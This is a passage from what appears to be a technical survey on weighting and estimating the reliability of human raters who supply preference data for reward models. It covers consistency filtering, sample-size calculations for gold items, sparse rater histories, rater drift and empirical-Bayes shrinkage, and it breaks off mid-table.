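The HelpSteer2 results raise the same doubt, because that dataset doesn't record who cast each vote. Huang and colleagues used each vote's position in the list instead, treating all the first votes as one rater, all the second votes as another, and so on. They argue that position still carries useful information, because estimated reliability ranges from 0.479 to 0.699 and some positions have more generous or more widely spread scores than others. They also cite the improved training results, but those can't settle the matter because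 their cause is in question. Positions could differ for reasons unrelated to any person's skill, for instance if later votes were collected only when the first raters disagreed.

A simple experiment on MultiPref, where the rater identities are real, could distinguish between the explanations. Shuffling the raters' names within each comparison and rerunning RGPO would leave the votes the same but make each rater's history meaningless. Any remaining gain would have to come from something other than the raters' identities.

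Some evidence suggests that those identities carry information. *RE-PO* (2025), another method that estimates raters' reliability during training, placed most MultiPref raters near a perfect score but always found a minority with much lower scores, even when it started by treating nearly everyone as reliable. RGPO's average score on the same dataset was 0.646, but the two scales aren't comparable, partly because RGPO lowers the score of anyone who fails to recognise ties.

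*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does without raters' identities altogether. It gives each comparison its own reliability $w_i$ and models the chance of the recorded choice as

$$\tfrac12+\left(w_i-\tfrac12\right)m_i,$$

where $m_i$ is the probability that the recorded choice is the true preference minus the probability that it is the reverse. This is Crowd-BT's formula with a reliability for each comparison in place of one for each rater. A separate weight for every comparison could explain away any choice that doesn't fit, so the method penalises departures from full trust ($w_i = 1$) and assumes that most comparisons are reliable. A specialist who catches an error that nobody else noticed could therefore look like a mistake, with no history of good judgments to prevent it.

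### When raters disagree about values

All of these methods treat disagreement as error. Huang and colleagues say their inferred preference is only a summary of conflicting votes and isn't meant to be the one objectively correct answer. But raters still get higher reliability scores when they agree with that summary.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer direct answers and 30% prefer cautious ones. On half of the comparisons, every rater votes by this preference. On the other half, one output is really better, and each rater picks it 90% of the time. With many raters on each comparison, the simple version of Dawid–Skene treats the majority's choices as correct, so it estimates an accuracy of 95% for the majority and 45% for the minority. An accuracy of 45% gives a log-odds weight of −0.20, so the minority's votes count slightly against whatever they choose, even on the comparisons where they are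 right 90% of the time. Equal weights would at least keep the 70–30 split in the data, and a reward model could learn it as a mild preference.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why the developer used human raters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three accounts of what raters supply. On the extension account, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to review. On the evidence account, they provide information about something that doesn't depend on the designers, either a fact or what a community thinks. On the authority account, a representative group of raters has standing, like a legislature, to decide how the system should behave, and its decisions needn't be correct by an outside standard. Coyne mostly discusses how to select raters, but the same reasoning applies to weights, since a weight of zero excludes a rater.

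| What raters supply | Example question | Whose judgments should count |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgment | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | People who judge as the designers would |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | People with expertise in the subject |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well |
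| Authority | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? | A random, representative group |

Weighting raters by subject expertise is justified only when they supply evidence about facts. A factual answer isn't always enough to justify it. The election question has a factual answer, but Coyne thinks the choice between answering and declining needs democratic input.

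Developers can also weight raters on other grounds. If raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, the developer can favour those who match the designers. Coyne puts OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT work in this category because the researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. On the authority account, a developer might give extra weight to a minority group that would otherwise always be outvoted, for fairness rather than accuracy. Coyne's example is jury learning, in which the developer chooses which groups should decide and in what proportions.

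The accounts also differ on how to check raters. Agreement between raters is a reasonable test if they are judging a fact or applying the designers' wishes, but a poor one if they represent a population with varied opinions. For that case, Coyne advises against both agreement measures and gold labels. Weighting a representative panel with Dawid–Skene would make its ratings less representative.

Coyne recommends splitting each task into separate qualities and collecting judgments on each in the way that suits it. The helpfulness votes that RGPO used combine several qualities, including correctness and length. Expertise is a good reason to trust a rater on correctness, but it doesn't give them a special claim to decide how long an answer should be. Somebody must still decide how much each quality counts in the final model. Coyne agrees but argues that any single score already contains such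 a decision, and that the same three accounts apply to who should make it.

### Filtering inconsistent raters

A developer could try to avoid penalising minority views by checking whether each rater's answers are consistent over time. Someone with unusual values should give the same answer when asked the same question again, while someone who is guessing often won't. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found many raters who failed this test in *Position*. In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of that request.

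Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these answers reflect no preference, so developers should check for real preferences before deciding how to combine the answers. They suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items. At 5%, this would add about $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. But developers can't use repeated items to detect a rater who consistently misunderstands the question, such as one who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else.

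One analysis of PluriHarms ratings measured each rater's inconsistency by dividing the variance of their ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance expected in a random selection of their ratings. Removing the raters with high ratios reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

The flips happen partly because the more consistent raters were also stricter. Raters below the median ratio gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than those above it, and the correlation between a person's ratio and their average rating was −0.65. In this dataset, filtering therefore makes the standard stricter as well as removing random noise. A developer who treated filtering as a purely technical clean-up would have changed the chatbot's safety policy without meaning to.

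It is less clear that the excluded raters were worse. The ratio measures how much a rater's scores vary across prompts on one theme, but those prompts can differ in how harmful they are. A rater who scores every question about weapons at 95 looks consistent, while one who gives 10 to a question about the history of weapons and 90 to a request for building instructions looks inconsistent. This could explain part of the link with strictness, because raters who call everything in a theme harmful vary little in their scores.

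The size of the effect is also uncertain. In simulations with random panels of five, Ghafouri and colleagues found that using only consistent raters flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only inconsistent raters flipped it on 11. They don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. The result therefore shows that the choice of raters matters, but not which choice is better.

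Some of the disagreement in the same dataset comes from stable differences between people. *PluriHarms* (2026) reports that predictions tailored to individual raters were significantly more accurate than predictions based on the consensus, which would be very unlikely if dissenting ratings were only noise. All the raters were in the United States and judged prompts in English, so raters worldwide might differ even more.

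### Separating viewpoint from helpfulness

Contributors to Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, write notes that add context to posts and rate one another's notes. The raters often disagree about politics. X shows a note publicly "if enough contributors from different points of view" rate it as helpful, so a large majority from one side isn't enough.

According to *Community Notes by X*, an explanation posted on the forum LessWrong, the algorithm records "not helpful" as 0, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "helpful" as 1. It then looks for numbers that explain each rating as a sum of four terms:

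$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how lenient user $u$ is. The product $f_u f_n$ represents the effect of viewpoint and is large when the user and the note lean the same way. The algorithm uses $i_n$, the part of the note's ratings that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains, as the note's helpfulness score. It infers viewpoints from which users rate the same notes alike, without any data on their politics, and attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint before attributing the rest to helpfulness.

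Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of $f_u = 1$ and 20 have $f_u = -1$, and set $\mu$ and $i_u$ to zero. The larger group all rate the first note helpful (1) and the smaller group all rate it unhelpful (0), so its average rating is 0.8. A second note averages 0.7 in each group. An equally weighted average ranks the first note higher. The model fits the first note's ratings with $i_n = 0.5$ and $f_n = 0.5$, and the second's with $i_n = 0.7$ and $f_n = 0$, so it ranks the second note higher.

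Members of the smaller group lose no influence when they disagree with the larger one, because the model treats the disagreement as a difference in viewpoint rather than an error. Dawid–Skene would have lowered their estimated reliability. A developer could add a similar viewpoint term to a reward model if each rater had judged enough comparisons to estimate their viewpoint.

This scoring method rewards broad acceptance, which isn't the same as accuracy. If one side rejects a correct note because it dislikes the conclusion, the note's score falls just as it would if the note were unfair. The method therefore suits questions about what a divided public will accept. For a question about medication dosage, the developer would do better to give more weight to a pharmacist's rating.

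## How many judgments an estimate of reliability needs

To tell apart two raters whose accuracy differs by ten percentage points, a developer needs hundreds of judgments from each on gold items, or thousands if it can only check their judgments against another rater's. Most public preference datasets have far fewer judgments per person.

### Low overlap and thin histories

Researchers use "sparse" for two different shortages. *Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers* (2017) uses it for low overlap, where only one worker labelled a task. *Learning from Crowds with Sparse and Imbalanced Annotations* (2021) uses it for thin histories, where each worker labels only a small part of the data because the project hired many workers to get labels quickly.

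Either shortage can occur without the other. If a developer buys 30,000 judgments, 60 raters could supply 500 each, or 3,000 raters could supply 10 each. With either group, the developer could collect one judgment on each of 30,000 comparisons or three on each of 10,000.

A method that copes with low overlap may still fail when each rater has given few labels. REALM learns from one label per item, but in its simulations only three raters divided up each set of questions, so each rater gave many labels. If a thousand raters divided up the same questions, each expertise value would depend on a handful of labels. *Coupled Confusion Correction* (2023) shows why the number of labels per rater matters for a similar method, which learns a table of error rates for each rater while training a neural network. Only the items that a rater labelled contribute to that rater's table. Other raters' labels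 improve the network's predictions but add no direct evidence about that rater.

Some theoretical results cover only one of the shortages. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) proves a limit on how accurate the final labels can be. The limit depends on the number of raters per task and the quality of the crowd, but not on how many tasks each rater does. This is because the proof uses an idealised estimator that is given every rater's accuracy, which a developer would first have to estimate from the raters' histories.

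*ResponseRank* (2025) trains a reward model using signs of how strongly a rater prefers an output, such as a quick decision. A quick decision for one rater may be a slow one for another, so the method compares each rater's times with that rater's other times. The paper kept one judgment for each MultiPref comparison, which left about 35 training comparisons per rater. To shrink the dataset, it removed whole raters rather than random comparisons. Cutting the dataset to a tenth of its size this way would leave about 23 raters with 35 comparisons each, whereas deleting comparisons at random would leave three or four per rater.

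### Sample sizes with gold items and with peers

Suppose one rater is right 70% of the time and another 60%. The developer wants a test that wrongly reports a difference between equal raters only 5% of the time and detects this real difference 80% of the time. With gold items, the number needed from each rater is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx \frac{7.85\times 0.45}{0.1^2} \approx 350.$$

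With only 20 gold items each, the weaker rater would score higher about 20% of the time and tie about 11% of the time.

Large differences are much easier to detect. Telling a 90% rater from a 60% rater takes about 30 gold items. A short entry test can therefore screen out the worst applicants, but it can't rank the rest, who often differ only slightly. Huang and colleagues found, for example, that most MultiPref raters had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8, in a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

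Without gold items, the developer can measure only how often each rater agrees with other raters. A peer who is right 70% of the time agrees with the better rater on 58% of comparisons and with the weaker one on 54%. This shrinks the gap between the two raters from ten points to four. The number of judgments needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it rises to about 2,400. Using a better peer, or several peers, would reduce that number.

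| Compared with | Better rater matches | Weaker rater matches | Judgments needed from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | 70% | 60% | 350 |
| One peer, right 90% of the time | 66% | 58% | 570 |
| Majority of three peers, each right 70% of the time | 61% | 56% | 1,200 |
| One peer, right 70% of the time | 58% | 54% | 2,400 |
| One peer, right 60% of the time | 54% | 52% | 9,800 |

The peers have to judge all of these comparisons too. If the developer wants separate estimates for ten subjects, every figure in the last column grows tenfold. Each rater would then need to make 3,500 judgments when checked against gold items, and 24,000 when checked against a single 70% peer, which would take 800 hours at two minutes per judgment.

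A cleverer algorithm can't remove this cost. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* supposes that each rater answers any given task with probability $\alpha$. In the worst case, estimating everybody's reliability to within $\varepsilon$ takes a number of tasks at least proportional to

$$\frac{1-a}{\alpha^2 a^4 \varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $a$ measures how informative the best available pair of peers is. For two equally good peers, it is twice the gap between their accuracy and chance, so it is 0.8 if they are right 90% of the time and 0.4 if they are right 70% of the time. $a^4$ is therefore sixteen times smaller for the weaker pair. The $\alpha^2$ appears because a task helps only if both members of a pair answered it. If each rater answers half as large a share of the tasks, the project needs four times as many tasks, and each rater answers twice as many.

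### A small error in one agreement rate

The three-rater formula recovers accuracies exactly from exact agreement rates, but it can magnify small errors. In the earlier example, raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 had agreement rates of 0.66, 0.58 and 0.54. Suppose the developer measures the last rate, between the two weaker raters, as 0.52. The estimate for the best rater becomes

$$p_1 = \tfrac12+\sqrt{\frac{0.16\times 0.08}{2\times 0.02}} \approx 1.07,$$

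which is impossible. The estimates for the other two fall to 0.64 and 0.57.

The formula divides by the weaker raters' agreement above chance, which was only 0.04, so measuring it 0.02 too low halves the divisor. If the two weaker raters share 600 comparisons, their measured agreement will be at least 0.02 too low about one time in six. If they share 100, it will be at or below 50% about one time in four, and the formula will then give no usable answer for the best rater.

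A developer could cap the estimate at 1, but the log-odds rule would then give that rater infinite weight. Methods that fit all the data together, such as Dawid–Skene, keep every accuracy between 0 and 1, but they can still give an estimate of exactly 0 or 1. This is probably what happened when Crowd-BT estimated that about half of its raters were perfect, from an average of 20 judgments each.

### Raters who share no comparisons

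If two raters share no comparisons, a developer can compare them only through other raters. Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues (2019) showed when this is possible in *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation*. In their graph, each rater is a point, and a line joins any two raters who have judged the same task. Assuming that everyone does better than chance, the rates at which raters agree determine every rater's accuracy if and only if no separate part of the graph is bipartite. A part is bipartite if its raters can be split into two groups so that no two raters in the same group have judged the same task.

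A developer could easily create this problem by accident. Suppose every comparison goes to one expert and one crowd worker, the experts are right 90% of the time, and the crowd workers 70%. Each expert then agrees with each crowd worker 66% of the time. But they would agree just as often if everybody were right 78% of the time, so no amount of data can show that the experts are better. More generally, multiplying every expert's distance from chance (50%) by some number, and dividing every crowd worker's by the same number, leaves all the agreement rates unchanged. MultiPref avoids the problem because two experts and two crowd workers judge each comparison, so raters overlap within each group.

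The condition describes only what a developer could learn from unlimited data. *Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers*, which studies the same problem, treats two workers as connected only if they share infinitely many tasks. Real pairs share very few. MultiPref has 25,651 possible pairs of raters, and the average pair shares about 2.4 comparisons. Ma and colleagues report that the average worker in the well-known RTE dataset overlapped with fewer than 2.5 others. That can't be right as stated, because about ten workers labelled each task. The figure is more likely the number of tasks an average pair shared, which would be close to MultiPref's average.

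Suppose two groups of raters share no comparisons. If the raters within each group overlap enough, the three-rater formula gives an accuracy for everyone, but the two sets of accuracies are comparable only if the groups' comparisons were equally hard. A group that scores 85% may have better raters than one that scores 65%, or it may have had easier comparisons.

The rationality parameter $\beta_j$ has a similar problem. In a model with a separate score for each output, each group has its own arbitrary scale, so values of $\beta_j$ in one group can't be compared with those in the other. A shared reward model partly connects the scales because it gives similar outputs similar scores. But *ResponseRank* points out that if raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

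### History lengths in preference datasets

MultiPref's 227 raters made 41,844 judgments, or 184 each on average, which is a lot by the standards of public data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from 3,603 people in five countries. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a reward model on 26,876 preference pairs from 1,391 participants in PRISM, or about 19 each. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers asked people whether they preferred chatbot answers that drew on their personal information, and kept 821 judgments from 87 participants, or about nine each. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models. By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

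The last column of the table shows how far apart two raters' accuracies must be for the test above to distinguish them, if both have histories of this length and every judgment is on a gold item. The figures assume that the two accuracies average 65%, and are only approximate for the shortest histories.

| Dataset | Judgments per rater | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 184 (mean) | 14 points |
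| Community Alignment | 67 (median) | 22 points |
| PRISM | 19 (mean) | 40 points |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 9 (mean) | about 50 points |
| Chatbot Arena | under 3 (mean) | none |

None of these datasets reaches 350, let alone 2,400. With the datasets in the bottom rows, a developer could at best tell an almost perfect rater from one who guesses. Some of these datasets also record personal opinions, for which there may be no right answer. Community Alignment's participants, for example, followed their own views rather than a rubric.

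The average number of judgments per rater can hide large differences between raters. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) examined three large image-labelling projects on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and found that the busiest 20% of workers did about 90% of the work. If MultiPref were that uneven, 45 raters would have more than 800 judgments each and the other 182 would have about 23 each. Most judgments would then come from raters with long histories, so weighting could still work fairly well. It would not help on a public arena if nearly everybody votes only a few times.

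Careless voters are also hard to detect in public arenas. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) notes that a careless vote often looks the same as an arbitrary choice between two equally good answers. It suggests checking whether each user's votes imply a ranking of the models similar to that of other users, but someone who has voted three times has compared only a few of an arena's 50 or more models.

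*3D Arena* (2025), a site for comparing AI-generated 3D objects, tests whether each user departs from the consensus more than chance would explain. It flagged 31 of 8,096 users and concluded that more than 99% were authentic. But the test's threshold of one in 100,000 is too strict to flag most users with few votes. If ordinary users side with the consensus 70% of the time, someone who always opposed it would need ten votes to be flagged, and someone who voted at random would typically need about 95. The lack of a flag therefore doesn't show whether a user with five votes is careful or careless.

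### Datasets without rater identifiers

A rater's history exists only if somebody records who made each judgment. HelpSteer2's publishers at first released only average scores, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). They later added the individual judgments, but without rater identifiers. Huang and colleagues say that many open preference datasets lack these identifiers and that very few have several judgments per comparison.

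Commercial developers presumably know more about their raters, because they have to pay them, but outsiders can't check. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis which found that the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that even datasets with identifiers rarely include how long a rater had been working or what they had just seen.

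### RGPO's lowest scores

Too few judgments per rater have distorted reliability scores in practice. When Huang and colleagues estimated the reliability of MultiPref's raters for RGPO, some scored below 0.4, close to the one third expected from someone who ignores the outputs. They traced most of these scores to raters who had judged very few comparisons, so the low scores are due more to limited data than to poor skill.

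RGPO's scoring makes this worse because accuracy on ties accounts for a third of each score. A rater with six judgments may have seen only one comparison that the algorithm classifies as a tie, so that one judgment determines a third of their score.

Huang and colleagues explain only the low scores, but chance can also raise a score. Some of the highest scores may belong to newcomers whose first few choices happened to match everyone else's. The effect on training is probably small, because people with few judgments affect few comparisons. The greater danger is that a developer who uses the scores to decide whom to keep could dismiss a good new rater over a few unlucky votes.

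### Raters who change over time

All the calculations so far assume that a rater's accuracy stays the same. If it changes, old judgments are a poor guide to the rater's current accuracy, so even a long history may contain little useful information.

Some raters' accuracy changes, even within one session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses CIFAR-10H, in which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled about 200 small photographs. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 labels and then deteriorated sharply. If that worker's accuracy were 98% for 120 labels and 60% for the next 80, the overall figure would be 83%, which describes neither period. Another worker improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. But the researchers chose these workers because their accuracy changed in distinct ways, so these examples don't show how common such changes are.

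Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that stress and fatigue could shift what raters prefer. Someone who has spent weeks reading distressing material might start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. Raters who work for the same company under the same conditions might shift together, and the change would then not show up as disagreement. This hypothesis rests mainly on evidence from content moderators, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence from people who compare AI outputs.

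They also use a standard formula for how much information is lost when observations come in groups that resemble one another. For groups of size $n$ with correlation $\rho$, the number of observations has to be divided by

$$1+(n-1)\rho.$$

If a workforce of 1,000 raters is divided into groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, it provides as much information as about 48 independent raters. The same formula applies to one person's sessions. If a rater makes 200 judgments in four sessions of 50, and good and bad days produce a correlation of 0.05 within a session, those judgments provide as much information as about 58 independent ones.

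Some direct evidence suggests that people's choices between AI outputs are unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had originally called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". If both choices are independent attempts to express a stable preference, the agreement formula implies that each attempt succeeds about 80% of the time. But without an immediate repeat, the result can't separate changes over three days from ordinary noise.

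Standards can also change over longer periods. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses votes on Chatbot Arena to argue that people now expect more from chatbots. Many of the models there are fixed versions, so a change in their ratings can't come from the models. But the voters also changed over those months, so rising standards across the site don't prove that any one person became stricter. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) cites a project that labeled the sentiment of texts in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, where agreement between raters visibly declined from batch to batch, though the project didn't investigate the cause.

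The best evidence against large changes in workers' accuracy over time comes from Hata and colleagues. They followed workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, some over nine months. Average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images, from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking other people's work. In a separate experiment, they varied how accurate workers had to be for their work to be accepted. Workers didn't adjust their quality to the requirement, and those who fell short tended to leave.

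Hata and colleagues also found that a worker's first five tasks predicted their accuracy months later with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for guessing that everyone is average. Each task consisted of writing 14 questions and answers, and three other workers checked every one, so the prediction used about 70 items with nearly reliable marks. With that much data, chance alone would produce an error of about three points. The result is good evidence that these workers' accuracy was stable, but it doesn't show that five judgments are enough to estimate it.

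The test also included only workers who went on to complete at least 200 tasks, which leaves out anyone who got tired and quit sooner. And checking whether zebras have stripes is easier than comparing two long answers about tax law. It seems reasonable to expect most regular raters to be fairly stable on simple work, but this is less certain for difficult or distressing work.

A developer who suspects that a rater's reliability is changing can give older judgments less weight, but this limits how much evidence can build up. If each judgment counts 1% less than the one after it, even an endless history provides only as much evidence as 199 equally weighted judgments. At 5%, the limit is 39. Both are below the 350 gold items needed to tell a 70% rater from a 60% one, so a developer who adapts this quickly to changes in a rater cannot reliably detect small differences between raters.

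### Thin histories on CQA sites

CQA sites have the same two shortages. Yuan and colleagues describe sparse data as a defining feature of expert finding on these sites and report that more than half of Quora questions have at most one answer. Most users have also written few answers, because a small minority contributes most of the content.

The sites appear to have two advantages. First, an answer contains more information than a judgment, because its text reveals the author's subject and many readers can vote on it. Second, a routing method needs only a few good people for each question, so it can choose from those with long histories and ignore everyone else.

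The extra information from votes helps less than it seems to, because a hundred votes on one answer show what readers thought of that answer, and the author's next one could be much worse. To learn how good someone usually is, the site needs more answers from them, and many answers get no votes. Liu, Song and Lin's SVM picked the best answerer less often once they included users with fewer than 50 answers, though part of the drop may come from having more candidates per question. Text helps more with predicting who will answer than how well, because one or two past answers can reveal a person's interests without showing whether they usually answer well.

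Developers can also collect more information with each judgment. MultiPref records how strongly the rater preferred the chosen output, how long they took, and separate verdicts on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* suggests asking voters to explain their choices in writing. A developer could learn more about a rater from 50 judgments with explanations than from 50 without, if someone checks the explanations.

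Question routing needs to find only a few suitable people, and the same would be true of assigning raters. Forty-two people making 1,000 judgments each could have produced all of MultiPref, and a developer could choose them from raters with long histories. Weighting existing data is harder because it requires a reliability estimate for everyone who took part.

Choosing the best people from many with short histories is risky on either kind of platform. If 1,000 raters are each right 65% of the time and each answers ten gold items, about 13 will get all ten right by luck. A site can reduce this risk by considering only people with a minimum number of accepted answers, provided enough people in the subject qualify. Enough probably do for a popular programming language, but for a rare one the site may have no better information about its users than a developer has about new raters.

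CQA sites still have one clear advantage, which is that mistakes do less harm there. If a site sends a question to the wrong person, other users can still answer it, and voters can mark down a bad answer. When a developer trusts the wrong rater and collects only one judgment per comparison, the bad judgment goes straight into the training data.

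## Estimating reliability when a rater has few judgments

Five judgments provide almost no evidence of a rater's reliability, so developers must also draw on other raters' records, facts about the rater, or tasks with known answers to get a usable estimate.

### Shrinkage toward the group average

Suppose a developer's earlier raters were right 70% of the time on average, and their true accuracies had a standard deviation of ten percentage points. A beta distribution with $a=14$ and $b=6$, written Beta(14, 6), describes such a group. Using it has the same effect as crediting every newcomer with 20 imaginary gold items, 14 of them right. After $k$ right answers on $m$ real items, the estimated accuracy is

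$$\hat p = \frac{14+k}{20+m} = \omega\,\frac{k}{m} + (1-\omega)\times 0.7, \qquad \omega = \frac{m}{m+20}.$$

The rater's own record has a weight $\omega$ of 0.2 after 5 items, 0.5 after 20 and 0.83 after 100. The group average gets the remaining weight.

| Gold items right | Raw accuracy | Log-odds weight from raw accuracy | Shrunk accuracy | Log-odds weight after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
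| 0 of 5 | 0% | minus infinity | 56% | 0.24 |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 0.41 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | infinite | 76% | 1.15 |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 2.20 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 2.20 | 87% | 1.87 |

After shrinkage, a newcomer who gets five out of five counts for less than someone with 18 out of 20.

The developer can estimate the group's average and spread from the data, an approach called empirical Bayes. If every rater answers 20 gold items, luck alone gives their scores a variance of about 0.01. If the scores actually have a variance of 0.02, the other 0.01 must come from real differences between raters. In general,

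$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of true reliability across raters and $V$ is the sampling variance of this rater's own estimate. The same formula works for other quantities, such as a rater's $\beta_j$.

Shrinkage reduces the average error across all raters, but it tends to increase the error for unusual ones. A newcomer who is right 95% of the time will typically get 19 of 20 gold items right and receive an estimate of only 82.5%. Two newcomers with the same record also receive the same estimate, even if one is more reliable than the other.

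### How PEBS corrects rating scales

Raj applied shrinkage to people who score outputs from 0 to 100. Some of them are more generous than others, and some use more of the scale. PEBS predicts the score that rater $j$ gives output $i$ from the reward model's own score $\hat r_i$:

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\,\hat r_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji}.$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the rater's general generosity (not the rationality parameter), $\alpha_j$ is how much their scores change with reward, and $\varepsilon_{ji}$ is noise. PEBS fits a separate line for each rater, then shrinks $\beta_j$ and $\alpha_j$ toward the population values. The reward model doesn't change.

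Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM participants with at least six ratings each. The typical error in predicting a held-out rating was 25.52 points with one line for all raters, 23.73 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.33 with shrinkage. Separate lines produced about four fifths of the improvement, and shrinkage produced the rest.

Shrinkage matters more for raters with few ratings. Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the common line, while shrunken lines did better than the common line from five ratings on. But at around three ratings, shrinkage did worse than the common line. Shrinking by the right amount shouldn't do worse on average, so three ratings are probably too few to estimate how noisy a rater's own line is. Raj recommends using the common line until a rater has five ratings.

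PEBS corrects how raters use a scale but doesn't establish whether they are right, so a rater who reliably gave high scores to false answers could still receive an excellent calibration. PEBS adjusts scores using a line with a positive slope, which keeps outputs in the same order. In 68.34% of cases, the calibrated scores correctly predicted which of two outputs a person preferred, with or without shrinkage.

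The correction also helps little when a developer collects only comparisons. Most of the gain came from adjusting for generosity. Shrinking the generosity estimate alone cut the error by 7.46%, compared with 8.58% for shrinking both estimates. But a generous rater adds the same points to both outputs, so the generosity cancels out when the rater chooses between them. On MultiPref, where people stated preferences on a five-point scale, PEBS reduced the error by only 0.47%, although a formula that had forecast its gains on other datasets predicted 17.96%. Raj attributes the failure to ratings that don't follow the bell-shaped distribution the method assumes.

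Raj also reports that shrinkage hurt 28.1% of raters. Shrinkage pulls the estimates for people with few ratings most strongly toward the average, so if those people come disproportionately from under-represented groups, it will erase some real differences.

### Pooling raters of the same kind

A single average is a poor guide if raters fall into distinct kinds. Suppose half of a workforce is right 90% of the time and the other half guesses and is right 50% of the time. The average is 70%, but no rater has that accuracy. A newcomer who gets five out of five gold items right has a 95% chance of belonging to the careful half, while one who gets three out of five right has a 19% chance.

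Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2014), in *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing*, built this idea into a Bayesian version of Dawid–Skene. Their model assumes that workers belong to a few communities, each with its own confusion matrix, and that each worker's matrix is a variation on their community's. The method estimates the communities, each worker's membership and the right answers together, and chooses the number of communities that makes the data most probable.

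In one of their datasets, workers compared two pages of search results and could answer "no preference". The model placed 19% of workers in two communities that were accurate or mostly accurate. Another 47% mostly chose one page or the other, and 34% almost always reported no preference. A few judgments may be enough to suspect that a new worker belongs to the last group. The group's confusion matrix then provides error rates even for kinds of items the worker hasn't judged.

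The table shows the model's lead over the best competing method. The middle column gives its largest lead as labels accumulated, and the last column gives its lead after training on all labels for the items with known answers.

| Task | Widest lead, in percent | Lead with all labels, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Compare search results | 8.4 | −0.9 |
| Compare lists of suggested searches | 7.5 | −1.3 |
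| Judge the sentiment of tweets | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Detect adult content | 3.9 | 1.2 |

Pooling helped most on the two comparison tasks while labels were scarce, and hurt slightly once they were plentiful. The middle column overstates the benefit because it uses the best moment for each task. Even so, its average is 5.6, below the 8% average gain Venanzi and colleagues report in their abstract. In *Bayesian Modelling of Community-Based Multidimensional Trust in Participatory Sensing Under Data Sparsity*, Venanzi applied the same idea to numeric reports of Wi-Fi hotspot locations and found it up to 49% more effective when data were sparse.

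Pooling helps less when most workers are of one kind. On the adult content task, 99% of workers fell into a single community, so the method was close to ordinary shrinkage. Like Dawid–Skene, it can also mistake a large community with a shared bias for the accurate one when there are no gold items.

### Raters who partly share tastes

Two raters may agree about clarity and disagree about length, so they don't fit neatly into one community or two. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, gave each person a mixture of shared tastes instead. In their model, crowdGPPL, the score of item $a$ for person $j$ is

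$$f_j(a) = t(a) + \sum_{c} w_{jc}\,v_c(a).$$

The consensus score $t(a)$ is the same for everybody. Each $v_c$ is a pattern of likes and dislikes common to many people, and $w_{jc}$ is how much person $j$ shares it. Both the consensus and the patterns depend on measurable features of the items, so similar items receive similar scores. As in the Bradley–Terry model, a person's choices depend on the differences between the items' scores.

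They tested crowdGPPL on people's preferences among kinds of sushi. The table shows how often each method predicted a person's choice between two kinds.

| Data | One model for everybody | A separate model for each person | crowdGPPL |
|---|---|---|---|
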